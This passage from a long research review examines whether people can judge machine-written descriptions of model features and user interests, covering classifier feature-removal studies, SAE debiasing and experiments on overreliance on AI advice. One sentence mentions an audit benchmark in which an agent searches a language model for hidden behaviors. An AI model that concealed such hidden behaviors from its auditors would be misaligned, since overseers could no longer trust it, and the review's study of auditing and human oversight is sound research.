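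The wording of a description also affected how people rated it. Three language models each described the same 15 tracks for one participant, who rated one description 7 out of 7 and the other two 4 out of 7. Across all participants, ratings depended on which language model had written the profile, but not on whether it covered a month or a year of listening.

Sguerra and colleagues then used the profiles to recommend music. For two of the three language models, profiles with higher ratings gave slightly better recommendations. For the third, ratings had no reliable link to recommendation quality. This agrees with the result on films, although here people rated profiles they had not edited. Recognizing their own edits therefore can't be the only reason people's approval of a description doesn't always match its accuracy.

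### Removing interests on Instagram and Facebook

*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi et al., 2026) describes a system that Meta runs on Instagram and Facebook. It shows people some of the interests that a language model has inferred about them, and lets them remove the wrong ones and add others. In a survey, 393 users rated 7,261 of the displayed interests and judged about 88.5% of them accurate.

Of the rejected entries, 41% described content the person had viewed but had no personal interest in, and another 29% described an interest that had been temporary. Such entries can describe someone's behavior correctly and still be wrong about what they want. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) reports a similar difference in a survey of video platform users. Over 80% said that a machine-written interest closely matched what they had watched, but 71% were strongly interested in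 seeing more of it. Similarly, the answers people choose in preference data can be a misleading guide to what they want.

Filtering can make displayed interests more accurate, but it also leaves out more correct ones. Guo and colleagues compared the inferred interests with a reference list written by a language model. When they required at least three past events to support each interest, the share of inferred interests that matched the list rose from 69.9% to 77.4%, but the share of the list that the system recovered fell from 46.2% to 28.7%. Filtering a menu of features would involve the same trade-off.

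Removing an interest on these apps doesn't retrain the underlying model. The system stores the removal separately and gives it priority over later inferences. Removed interests can still return through ordinary recommendations. In a randomized experiment, Guo and colleagues also moved similar content down the ranking, which reduced same-day reappearances by 11.8% compared with the existing filter alone. The existing filter had blocked the topic the user asked to remove but let some related content through.

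Here too, people's approval differed from their behavior. People who had declared an interest liked videos matching it 11.55% of the time, compared with 9.90% for other recommendations. But they skipped the matching videos slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each. The comparison was not randomized, so the videos may have differed in other ways. Still, a developer who counted only likes would judge the system more favorably than one who also measured viewing time.

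### Tests with assigned preferences

When people report their own tastes, researchers have nothing to check the reports against. An older line of work avoids this problem by telling participants what to prefer. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 36 people learned to calculate how tasty a mushroom was from properties such as color, smell and weight. Twelve only chose the better of two mushrooms, twelve also compared the mushrooms property by property, and twelve did both of these and described in words which properties mattered.

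Peng and colleagues treated any property that a person didn't mention as irrelevant, and used this assumption to create more training data. Suppose someone prefers a mushroom with a poison level of 0 and a weight of 1 to one with a poison level of 10 and a weight of 2, and mentions only the poison. The method adds a second pair with the weights swapped, and again labels the mushroom with a poison level of 0 as preferred. Weight no longer predicts the choice, so the two pairs together don't train the model to prefer lighter or heavier mushrooms.

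With these extra pairs, the model learned the assigned preferences from fewer examples, especially when only a few properties mattered. People who described what mattered did not report significantly more difficulty than those who only chose, although a difference could easily go undetected in groups of twelve. Swapping can cancel a concept, but Peng and colleagues point out that it is hard to do with text, where one cannot simply exchange the toxicity of two answers and leave everything else unchanged.

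A person may also care about something that isn't on the list. In the robot-training method from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), when someone corrects the robot in ordinary language, a language model checks whether the existing list covers the complaint and proposes a new entry if it doesn't. The model can also hide irrelevant entries. A menu that offers only accept and veto doesn't let people add entries.

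In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), twelve people taught a simulated robot arm to carry a mug by choosing between pairs of movements. They followed four assigned goals, such as staying away from a laptop. In some versions, the robot first named the goal it was unsure about. In some, it also started from a better estimate of what it already knew. Each change significantly improved the accuracy of what the robot learned, but participants' approval did not improve.

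Participants found the questions easier when the robot named the goal, but they showed no significant preference when ranking the four versions overall. The version with only the better starting estimate ranked last on average, even though that estimate improved the results. Twelve people are too few to rule out a real preference, but the ranking would have been a poor way to choose the best version.

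In the experiment with people, the robot always named the right goal. Merker and colleagues tested mistaken diagnoses only in simulation, where wrongly marking a well-taught goal as uncertain discarded good information. The robot then did worse until further answers replaced that information.

Some participants disliked concentrating on one goal, and one wasn't sure how much to prioritize it over the others. The simulations suggest the complaint was fair. When only one goal was uncertain, asking people to focus on it alone helped at first, but performance later declined because their answers contained no information about how to balance it against the other goals. Similarly, a reviewer who vetoes flattery hasn't told the developer how much warmth or politeness the reviewer would give up to remove it.

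## Experiments in which people removed features from classifiers

Wojtowicz and colleagues asked people to correct a model's guesses about them. In older studies, most of them from 2019 to 2024, people judged the features of a classifier, a model that sorts its input into categories such as positive and negative reviews. They mostly saw words or images, not machine-written descriptions. Classifiers are much simpler than chatbots, but they make success easy to measure, because researchers can switch a feature off and count how many answers the classifier then gets right.

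### Judging features from words and pictures

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) hired crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments, to judge the features of small text classifiers. Each classifier had 30 features. Workers saw each feature as a word cloud of the short phrases that activated it, with those that activated it most strongly in the largest type. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his".

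The workers only chose which category, if any, the phrases suggested. They didn't have to decide whether to keep the feature. The researchers then compared the majority answer of ten workers with how the classifier used the feature. They switched the feature off if the classifier treated "loves his" as a sign of a negative review, or if workers saw no link to either category.

The classifier turns its feature activity $f$ into probabilities $p$ with a table of weights $W$ and a constant $b$. Switching features off adds a second table, $Q$, which has zeros for those features and ones for the rest:

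$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\left((W \odot Q)\,f + b\right)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the two tables are multiplied entry by entry, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. Suppose a classifier sorts posts into Christian and atheist. One post mentions Jesus, which activates a feature at strength 1 and adds 1 to the Christian score. Its author's name is Keith, which activates another feature at strength 2 and adds 2 to the atheist score. If $b$ is zero, the classifier gives the post a 27% chance of being Christian. Turning off the name feature changes the scores to 1 and 0, which raises the chance to 73%. After switching features off, the researchers retrained only these final weights.

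In the first experiment, the researchers sorted the features into three groups of ten according to the workers' answers. Switching off the best-rated group hurt performance far more than switching off the worst-rated group. Without the worst-rated group, a restaurant-review classifier became slightly more accurate, but an Amazon-product classifier became slightly less accurate. So people who knew nothing about the classifier could tell strong features from weak ones, although some of the features they rated poorly were still useful. The method worked less well on another type of network, perhaps because the word clouds represented that network's features inaccurately.

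Images can give a reviewer more information. In *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021), crowd workers judged 1,160 visual features, five for each of 232 kinds of object in a standard collection of photographs. For each feature, workers saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps of the areas responsible, and copies of the images altered to exaggerate what the feature responded to. They also saw a definition of the object and other photographs of it. They then said whether the feature responded to the object itself, a separate object or the background.

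The different views helped resolve ambiguities. One heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and only the exaggerated image showed that the feature responded to the wires. A majority of five workers judged 160 features to be spurious, meaning that they responded to something that often appears with the object but isn't part of it, such as fingers in pictures of Band-Aids. For space bars, miniskirts and seatbelts, all five features were judged spurious.

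Singla and Feizi then checked whether these judgments held for more images. For each spurious feature, they took the 65 images of the object that activated the feature most, and had workers compare the top five with the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 features, a majority said the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in both sets. This is encouraging, but the 65 images were the strongest 5% for that object, so the check didn't cover weaker activations, which descriptions often fit badly.

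Rather than remove features, Singla and Feizi used the workers' judgments to test other models, adding visual noise to parts of the images. A standard model recognized 95.4% of drakes (male ducks). Noise over any of the spurious areas, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise over the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. The workers' judgments of one model's features, each based on five images, had revealed a serious weakness in a different model.

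### Results on new data

A feature can be a bad reason for an answer and still help the classifier on data like its training data. Removing it can therefore look like a success or a failure, depending on the test data.

In another *FIND* experiment, the classifier had learned to separate Christian from atheist posts in online newsgroups, partly by using the names of people who posted there, such as Keith and Schneider. Based on the workers' answers, the researchers switched off about 14 of the 30 features. On new posts from the same newsgroups, the F1 score fell slightly, from 0.853 to 0.828. On web pages about religion, where those names were no help, it rose from 0.731 to 0.799.

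The gain was smaller when the training data had no such obvious shortcut. In a classifier trained on clothing reviews, six features were switched off based on the workers' answers. One responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which are common in positive reviews but aren't positive themselves. The classifier's average score on reviews of music, restaurants and mixed products improved a little.

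Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, found no benefit from having people remove features. They recruited 25 people with some machine-learning training and gave each a film-review classifier that used about 6,460 words and short phrases as features. Participants went through 56 of the most informative words, one at a time, and decided whether each was relevant. For each word, they saw ten snippets of reviews containing it and the classifier's score on 100 practice reviews with and without that word as a feature. If they rejected a word, the classifier retrained without it before they saw the next one.

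By the end, the average score on the practice reviews had risen from 0.767 to 0.807. On 2,500 reviews that participants had not used, it fell from 0.774 to 0.763, a difference that could be due to chance. With only 100 practice reviews, a few unusual ones can make a good word look harmful. Each removal may seem sensible, but together the removals fit the classifier to those 100 reviews.

Participants didn't follow the practice scores very closely, however. They removed about 28 words each. About 14 of those removals matched the scores, compared with about 13 if they had chosen words at random. Participants relied much more on what the words meant, and in a survey afterwards they rated meaning as far more important than the scores.

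In a companion experiment, 100 crowd workers judged 56 words with invented scores. A word's emotional force influenced their decisions about three times as much as its score did. People with machine-learning training gave the two factors almost the same weights as the crowd workers did, though they were more consistent with one another. This counts against the idea that expert reviewers would automatically do this job better.

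Wu and colleagues also simulated 97,200 rounds of feature selection to see whether a different approach would have helped. They varied the data, the type of classifier and the rule for choosing features, including rules based only on meaning or only on scores. No rule reliably improved performance on new data, and selection became more likely to hurt performance as the training set grew. The classifiers were old and simple types, so the result may not apply to a language model trained on hundreds of thousands of answer pairs.

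Judging features by their meaning also fails when a useful feature looks wrong. Qu, Arguello and Wang give the example of the word "problems", which predicts positive product reviews, presumably because so many customers write "no problems". Someone who saw only the word would think the classifier had made a mistake. The rule in *FIND* would switch off such a feature, because it treats every disagreement between people and the classifier as the classifier's error.

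The studies by Lertvittayakumjorn and Wu need not conflict. Wu and colleagues tested their classifiers on additional film reviews, where any accidental shortcut in the training data would still work, while the clearest gains in *FIND* came on text from a different source. Each decision also mattered more in *FIND*, where a classifier had 30 features instead of thousands.

The same issue arises with a veto on preference data. If people often chose answers with emojis, a model that hasn't learned to use emojis will be worse at predicting those choices. A successful veto would therefore look like a failure if the model were scored on more pairs from the same dataset.

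### Faults the reviewers knew about

Some experiments used classifiers with a known fault. In one, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained classifiers to tell surgeons from nurses using short biographies. Because most of the surgeons were men and most of the nurses were women, the classifiers partly relied on gender. The researchers firmly told workers not to count words about gender as evidence for either job.

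About 11 of the 30 features were switched off based on the workers' answers. A measure of how unevenly false positives affected men and women dropped from 0.250 to 0.163, and the same measure for false negatives dropped from 0.338 to 0.149. Some features mixed gender with the job, as in "she supervises nursing students", and workers reasonably judged these relevant to nursing. When one annotator later switched off every feature with prominent gendered words, the bias fell further, and the F1 score was 0.933, down from 0.950 at the start.

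The same procedure backfired on a detector of abusive language that tended to treat text about women as abusive even when it wasn't. Switching off 12 features based on workers' answers increased the gender bias. Many of the remaining features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". Workers were right that these phrases were abusive, but keeping the features also kept the link between women and abuse. With fewer features left, the classifier may have relied more on the remaining ones. A stricter annotator switched off 18 features, which reduced bias on most measures but also lowered accuracy somewhat.

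Switching off a mixed feature loses some ability to detect abuse, while keeping it preserves some bias, so neither choice would have been fully right. A reviewer faces the same problem when a menu entry covers two concepts.

SAEs were meant to separate such mixtures. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used SAE features in a method they call SHIFT. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was of one gender and every nurse of the other, so the classifier could fit the data by learning either profession or gender. On balanced data, with both genders in both jobs, its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned to detect gender.

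SHIFT first looks for the features that matter most to the classifier. If $m$ is the classifier's error on a text $x$ and $a$ is a feature's activity, the effect of switching the feature off is

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid a = 0) - m(x) \approx -a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Measuring the exact effect of switching off each feature requires a separate run of the model, so Marks and colleagues estimated it from the slope, which is how much the error changes per unit of the feature's activity. If a feature has an activity of 3 and each extra unit lowers the error by 0.2, switching it off should raise the error by about 0.6. For better accuracy, they averaged the slope over ten points between the feature's actual activity and zero. They then inspected the most influential features by hand and removed 55 that had nothing to do with the profession.

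This worked very well, but *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the task was too easy to be a good test. The table combines results from the paper and the post. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession on which the classifier performed worst.

| Change to the classifier | Correct profession | Worst group |
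|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Remove the 55 features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Remove the 55 features, then retrain | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Remove only the 10 features closest to the input words | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Remove only the other 45 features | 84% | 58.5% |
| Delete gendered words from the training data, with no SAE | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Train on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

Removing the ten features closest to the input words, which respond to particular words more than to wider meaning, gave almost the whole benefit. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the text worked at least as well as SHIFT with retraining, but with a classifier that read an earlier layer of the model than Marks and colleagues used. At their layer, deleting the words gave 86.5%.

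The post concludes that researchers should test SHIFT on concepts that are harder to separate, such as flattery and correctness, but it doesn't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. Flattery was one of the behaviors that Bhalla and colleagues struggled to prevent.

Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove unwanted signals without knowing in advance what they are. In their test, however, they chose the unwanted signal, gender, themselves. Anyone who knows to look for gender will immediately recognize a feature for female pronouns. The experiment shows that experts can remove an unwanted signal they already know about, but it is much weaker evidence that they would have noticed an unfamiliar one.

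### Faults nobody mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether a warning matters. They trained image classifiers to rely on an artificial signal, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images changed its answer to the category associated with that signal more than 85% of the time.

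They then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. They warned one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw only the model's answers, while others also saw heatmaps, the most influential training images, or scores for how much the model relied on named concepts. The table gives the median ratings.

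| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept scores still rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, so they may have sensed something was wrong. But they rated it 3, the middle of the scale, which would be unlikely to stop a release.

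Concept scores are the closest of these explanations to a menu of features, but someone has to name each concept before the method can test it. When Adebayo and colleagues left the artificial signal out of the list of concepts, the scores for the other concepts looked much the same for sound and faulty models. An SAE produces its menu of features without anyone having to guess the fault first.

An automatically generated list of concepts can still miss the fault. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that finds concepts by cutting images into segments. It isolated the text tag in only a quarter of the test images and did not work for stripes or blur. Heatmaps often highlighted the artificial signal even when the model ignored it.

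*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanation methods may reveal unknown faults. It scores a method by whether its explanations differ between models with and without the fault. A difference means that the explanations contain evidence of the fault, but a reviewer usually has no fault-free model for comparison and might not notice it.

*FIND* and *Salient ImageNet* also give some reason for optimism. Nobody told the workers to look for the names of newsgroup members or for water around ducks, but their answers exposed both. They didn't need to suspect a fault, because they only had to answer a narrow question about one feature at a time. Adebayo and colleagues asked participants to judge a whole model, which is much harder.

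Those narrow questions worked because the categories had clear definitions. Most people know, for example, that water is not part of a duck. A good chatbot answer has no equally clear definition, so a reviewer of preference data can't apply the same test and might well approve something like the invented links.

The table compares the five studies.

| Study | Who judged | What they saw | Did they know the fault? | Result on new data |
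|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues | Crowd workers | Word clouds, without full examples | Yes for gender, no for names | Better on text from other sources, slightly worse on similar text; mixed results for gender bias |
| Singla and Feizi | Crowd workers | Five images per feature, with heatmaps and exaggerated copies | No | Judgments held on more images; no features removed |
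| Wu and colleagues | People with machine-learning training | Words, ten snippets and scores | No | No improvement on similar text |
| Marks and colleagues | The researchers | What each feature responds to or causes | Yes | Large improvement on balanced data |
| Adebayo and colleagues | 200 people, half with machine-learning experience | Heatmaps, training images or concept scores | Only those with a warning | No features removed |

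The studies differ in too many ways to show how much the examples helped. Wu's participants saw more context for each word than Lertvittayakumjorn's did and still achieved less. A reviewer can use examples to correct a misreading of a feature, but can't learn from them how much the model depends on the feature or what else would change if it were removed.

### Simulated and automated reviewers

In *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020) designed a system in which users define a concept by accepting or rejecting items from medical records. The user starts a concept such as "anxiety" with one item, for example a diagnosis of generalized anxiety, and the system then proposes others. The user should accept an anti-anxiety drug such as lorazepam because it belongs to the concept. The user should reject a diagnosis of insomnia, even though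 it might improve the system's predictions, because it describes a different condition.

The system shortlists the 5% of items that would most improve its predictions, then proposes the one the user seems most likely to accept, judging by earlier answers. After ten proposals for each concept, its concepts matched the intended ones better than those of rival methods. On psychiatric records, for example, they were right 78% of the time, compared with 65% for the best rival.

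In these tests, a program played the user and accepted exactly the items on a prepared list, so it never made a mistake. Lage and Doshi-Velez leave open how accurately people could give this feedback. They also point out that a person might accept an item that seems right but makes the concept worse. An early mistake could lead to others, because the system uses each accepted item to choose what to propose next. For example, if someone wrongly accepted insomnia, the system might soon propose sleeping pills.

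Simulated users are also an uncertain guide to real ones, as the study of moral dilemmas showed. In *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) reviewed ways to turn feedback into changes to a model, including adding and removing features. They found that the field had paid too little attention to people such as doctors, lawyers and social workers, who know the subject but not the technology. In their account, an engineer has to translate what these people say into a change to the data, the training objective or the model itself. That translation can introduce errors even when the expert's judgment was right.

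Several successors to SHIFT from 2025 and 2026 take the person out of the decision. One, concept ablation fine-tuning, moves the removal into training, as explained earlier. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses an automated test based on SHIFT, in which software trains a detector for the unwanted signal and removes the features that contribute most to it. The test scores a method by how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

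$$S = \frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{original}}}$$

The $A$ terms are the accuracies after removing features, before removing them, and after training on balanced data. With the figures for professors and nurses, removing the original 55 features would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. The score is convenient for comparing SAEs, but the software needs examples of the unwanted signal to train its detector, so the test only covers known faults. It also leaves out the step where a person recognizes a feature as unwanted.

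Other recent systems give people a smaller role or none. *Follow the Features* (2026) selects training examples automatically by their SAE features and mentions SHIFT as an example of how people could intervene. In *Less is Enough* (2026), GPT-4o mini interprets each feature from the ten passages that activate it most, and people only check its work.

In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent looks for hidden behaviors in a language model, and one of its tools lists active SAE features with their descriptions. To shorten the list, Claude Haiku 4.5 first discards features that seem low-level or syntactic. This is a reasonable way to save a reader's time, but a similar filter might well have removed the most useful features in the SHIFT experiment, which were the ones closest to individual words, such as pronouns.

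## Why people accept wrong descriptions

The crowd workers who judged classifier features could see the words or pictures themselves. Someone who reads a feature description has to rely on a machine's description of the feature, and may not notice that accepting it is a decision. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on a similar situation, in which a person follows or rejects an AI system's advice. The experiments below did not use feature descriptions, but they show how people treat machine-generated statements. On average, people did better with advice than without it, but they were poor at telling good advice from bad.

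### Measuring reliance

Overreliance is the share of wrong statements that a person accepts, and underreliance is the share of correct statements that a person rejects. Accepting a feature description means believing it, whether the reviewer then blocks the feature or lets the model learn it. For example, a reviewer who vetoes a feature because it is described as "flattery" has accepted the description.

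People can show no overreliance because they reject all advice, or no underreliance because they accept all of it, so neither measure alone shows much about how well they judge advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore uses a stricter definition of appropriate reliance, which requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates this ability from a general readiness to say yes. If $H$ is the share of right descriptions that a reviewer believes and $F$ is the share of wrong ones, then

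$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.9)$ is about 1.28. $d'$ measures how well a reviewer can tell right descriptions from wrong ones, with 0 meaning not at all. $c$ is negative for reviewers who lean towards believing descriptions and positive for those who lean towards doubting them.

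The table compares two imaginary reviewers.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right descriptions believed | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong descriptions believed | 70% | 85% |
| $d'$ | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| $c$ | −0.90 | −1.34 |
| Correct judgments if half the descriptions are right | 60% | 55% |
| Correct judgments if 90% are right | 84% | 87% |

Reviewer B believes more of the right descriptions than Reviewer A does, but is worse at telling right descriptions from wrong ones. B still makes more correct judgments when more than three-quarters of the descriptions are right, and when 90% are right, someone who believed every description would do better than either reviewer. A new screen could therefore raise reviewers' average accuracy by making them more trusting, without helping anyone spot mistakes.

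*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments. The tasks ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos, and the AI was right 77% of the time. When its answer contradicted a person's own, people switched to it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. These averages give a $d'$ of only about 0.43. They also give a $c$ of about +0.63, so people leaned towards their own answers and missed a lot of good advice. Overreliance is therefore not inevitable, at least when people have an answer of their own.

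### Explanations that persuade

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether people catch more of an AI system's mistakes when it gives its reasons. Of their 1,626 crowd workers, some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test. In earlier studies the AI had usually been much better than the people, so people did well by simply following it. Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the two were about equally good.

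All participants who had AI help saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI alone was right 84% of the time. People with AI help were right 89% of the time without explanations and 88% with them.

Average accuracy hardly changed because two effects cancelled out. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If an AI is right 84% of the time, a gain of one percentage point in people's accuracy when it is right offsets a loss of about five points when it is wrong.

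Better explanations did not solve the problem. Bansal and colleagues wrote some explanations themselves, and participants liked these more. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw them found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw no explanation, but the first group was not significantly more accurate. The people who corrected guesses about their taste in films showed a similar gap between approval and accuracy.

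Part of the reason is that few people used the explanations as a check. In a sample of comments from participants who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% said they used them to test the AI's reasoning. Some used the highlighting to read faster. If a review opens with praise and ends with criticism, the highlighted praise is real evidence for the wrong answer, and a hurried reader may not get to the criticism.

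The book reviews were an exception, where explaining the AI's answer made people about five points more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to people. Participants also learned after every review whether they had been right, so they could see the AI fail and start to trust it less.

### Detail that hides a mistake

Showing people how a model works can also distract them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had 3,800 members of the public estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

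The test included an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms raised the model's price estimate by $700,000, far too much for such a small home. People who saw the model's formula corrected this mistake less than people who didn't. The result was the same with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average.

Participants who saw the formula in its simplest form, with only two features, were the best at predicting the model's output, but this understanding did not help them notice when the model was wrong.

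Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers drew attention away from the apartment itself. Two further experiments fit this explanation. In one, people estimated every price before seeing the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model. In the other, a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and the formula again did essentially no harm.

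Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that people can mistake extra detail for evidence that an AI system's advice is correct. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with a system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the system's separate result for each source. The researchers arranged the cases so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed, so agreement was no guide to whether the advice was correct.

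People treated agreement between the sources as a reason to follow the advice, but seeing the sources disagree did not change their decisions. Written explanations also made people follow the advice more often. The explanations improved accuracy, but when advice is right three times out of four, following it more often is enough to improve it.

### Longer answers and greater confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied how people judge text from a language model. Each of the 301 participants read the model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Most participants didn't know enough to answer the questions themselves.

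The researchers measured judgment with the AUC, which is the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. People who read the model's ordinary explanations averaged about 0.6. On the standard assumptions of signal detection theory,

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

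where $\Phi$ is the reverse of $z$ and turns a position on the bell curve back into a share. An AUC of 0.6 is therefore equivalent to a $d'$ of about 0.36. The model's own internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, or a $d'$ of roughly 1. So the model held much better information about its mistakes than its explanations passed on.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. For one group of questions, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People trusted the answers more as the explanations got longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest version.

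People thought answers that began with "I am not sure" were much less likely to be right than answers that began with "I am sure". Ordinary explanations mostly lacked such cues, and readers often took a confident tone as a sign that the answer was right.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Telling these people to be more sceptical would probably have made their answers worse, since they couldn't tell which of the model's answers were wrong.

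### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, rather than being simply gullible, as the results so far might suggest. In five studies, 731 people looked for the right exit from a maze with four exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and in most of the studies it was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted the path it proposed, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

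The highlighting made no difference to overreliance in small mazes, since people could easily solve those themselves, and no clear difference in medium mazes. It reduced overreliance in large mazes, with 50 squares on each side, where following a highlighted line to see whether it hits a wall is much less work than solving the maze.

The same information did not help when it was in a less convenient form. Some participants got the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right, up", and had to match each word to a step in the maze. They overrelied about as much as people who had no explanation. Another version turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, which reduced overreliance to zero. Only 15 people tried that version, but the result suggests that people rarely follow advice when they can plainly see that it is wrong.

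Participants also overrelied less when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. If a fifth of the suggestions are wrong and a careful check catches every error, checking is worth an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one, so it is quite reasonable not to check at the lower rate.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a larger experiment with similar results, in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. People were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favorably. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to check.

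### When explanations help

The maze studies seem to contradict the studies in which explanations made people more trusting. Much of the difference probably comes from what a wrong explanation looked like. In the mazes, every wrong suggestion had a fault anyone could see, a wall blocking the path. A wrong answer in the reviews and logic questions came with the strongest argument for it, so reading the explanation carefully might only make the answer more convincing.

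*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) contrasts merely fluent explanations, which can give people an illusion of understanding, with explanations that show people where the model's reasoning differs from their own. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. For readers to notice a mistake, the explanation therefore has to contain some sign of it that they can recognize.

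Readers also have to think checking is worth the effort. An explanation can help if it makes checking much easier than doing the task from scratch and the answer matters enough. When reading the explanation takes about as much work as the task, as with a logic question, people may accept the AI's answer without checking it.

These conditions help explain the averages across many studies. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. In tasks where people chose from fixed options, as a reviewer does, the loss was 0.27. Adding explanations made no significant difference.

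The clearest pattern was that the combination of people and AI beat both by 0.46 when people were better at the task, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that used the same design and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
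| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at knowing when to trust the AI. For example, people who can barely spot a fake review have little basis for judging whether the AI has spotted one.

The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, published a much larger analysis in October 2026. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers on generative AI. They found much the same pattern as before, although almost none of the studies overlapped. People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. So far, more capable AI has not made people better at combining its judgment with their own.

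In the newer analysis, however, people gained more from AI help when the AI's answers came with explanations. The explanations may have made people follow the AI more without helping them to spot errors. The analysis compared people who had AI help with people working alone, so if the AI is better than they are, anything that makes them follow it more will raise their score. Other differences between the studies that used explanations and those that didn't could also account for the link.

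### Experts and novices

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking the evidence. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error it can lead to. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the system did not prompt them.

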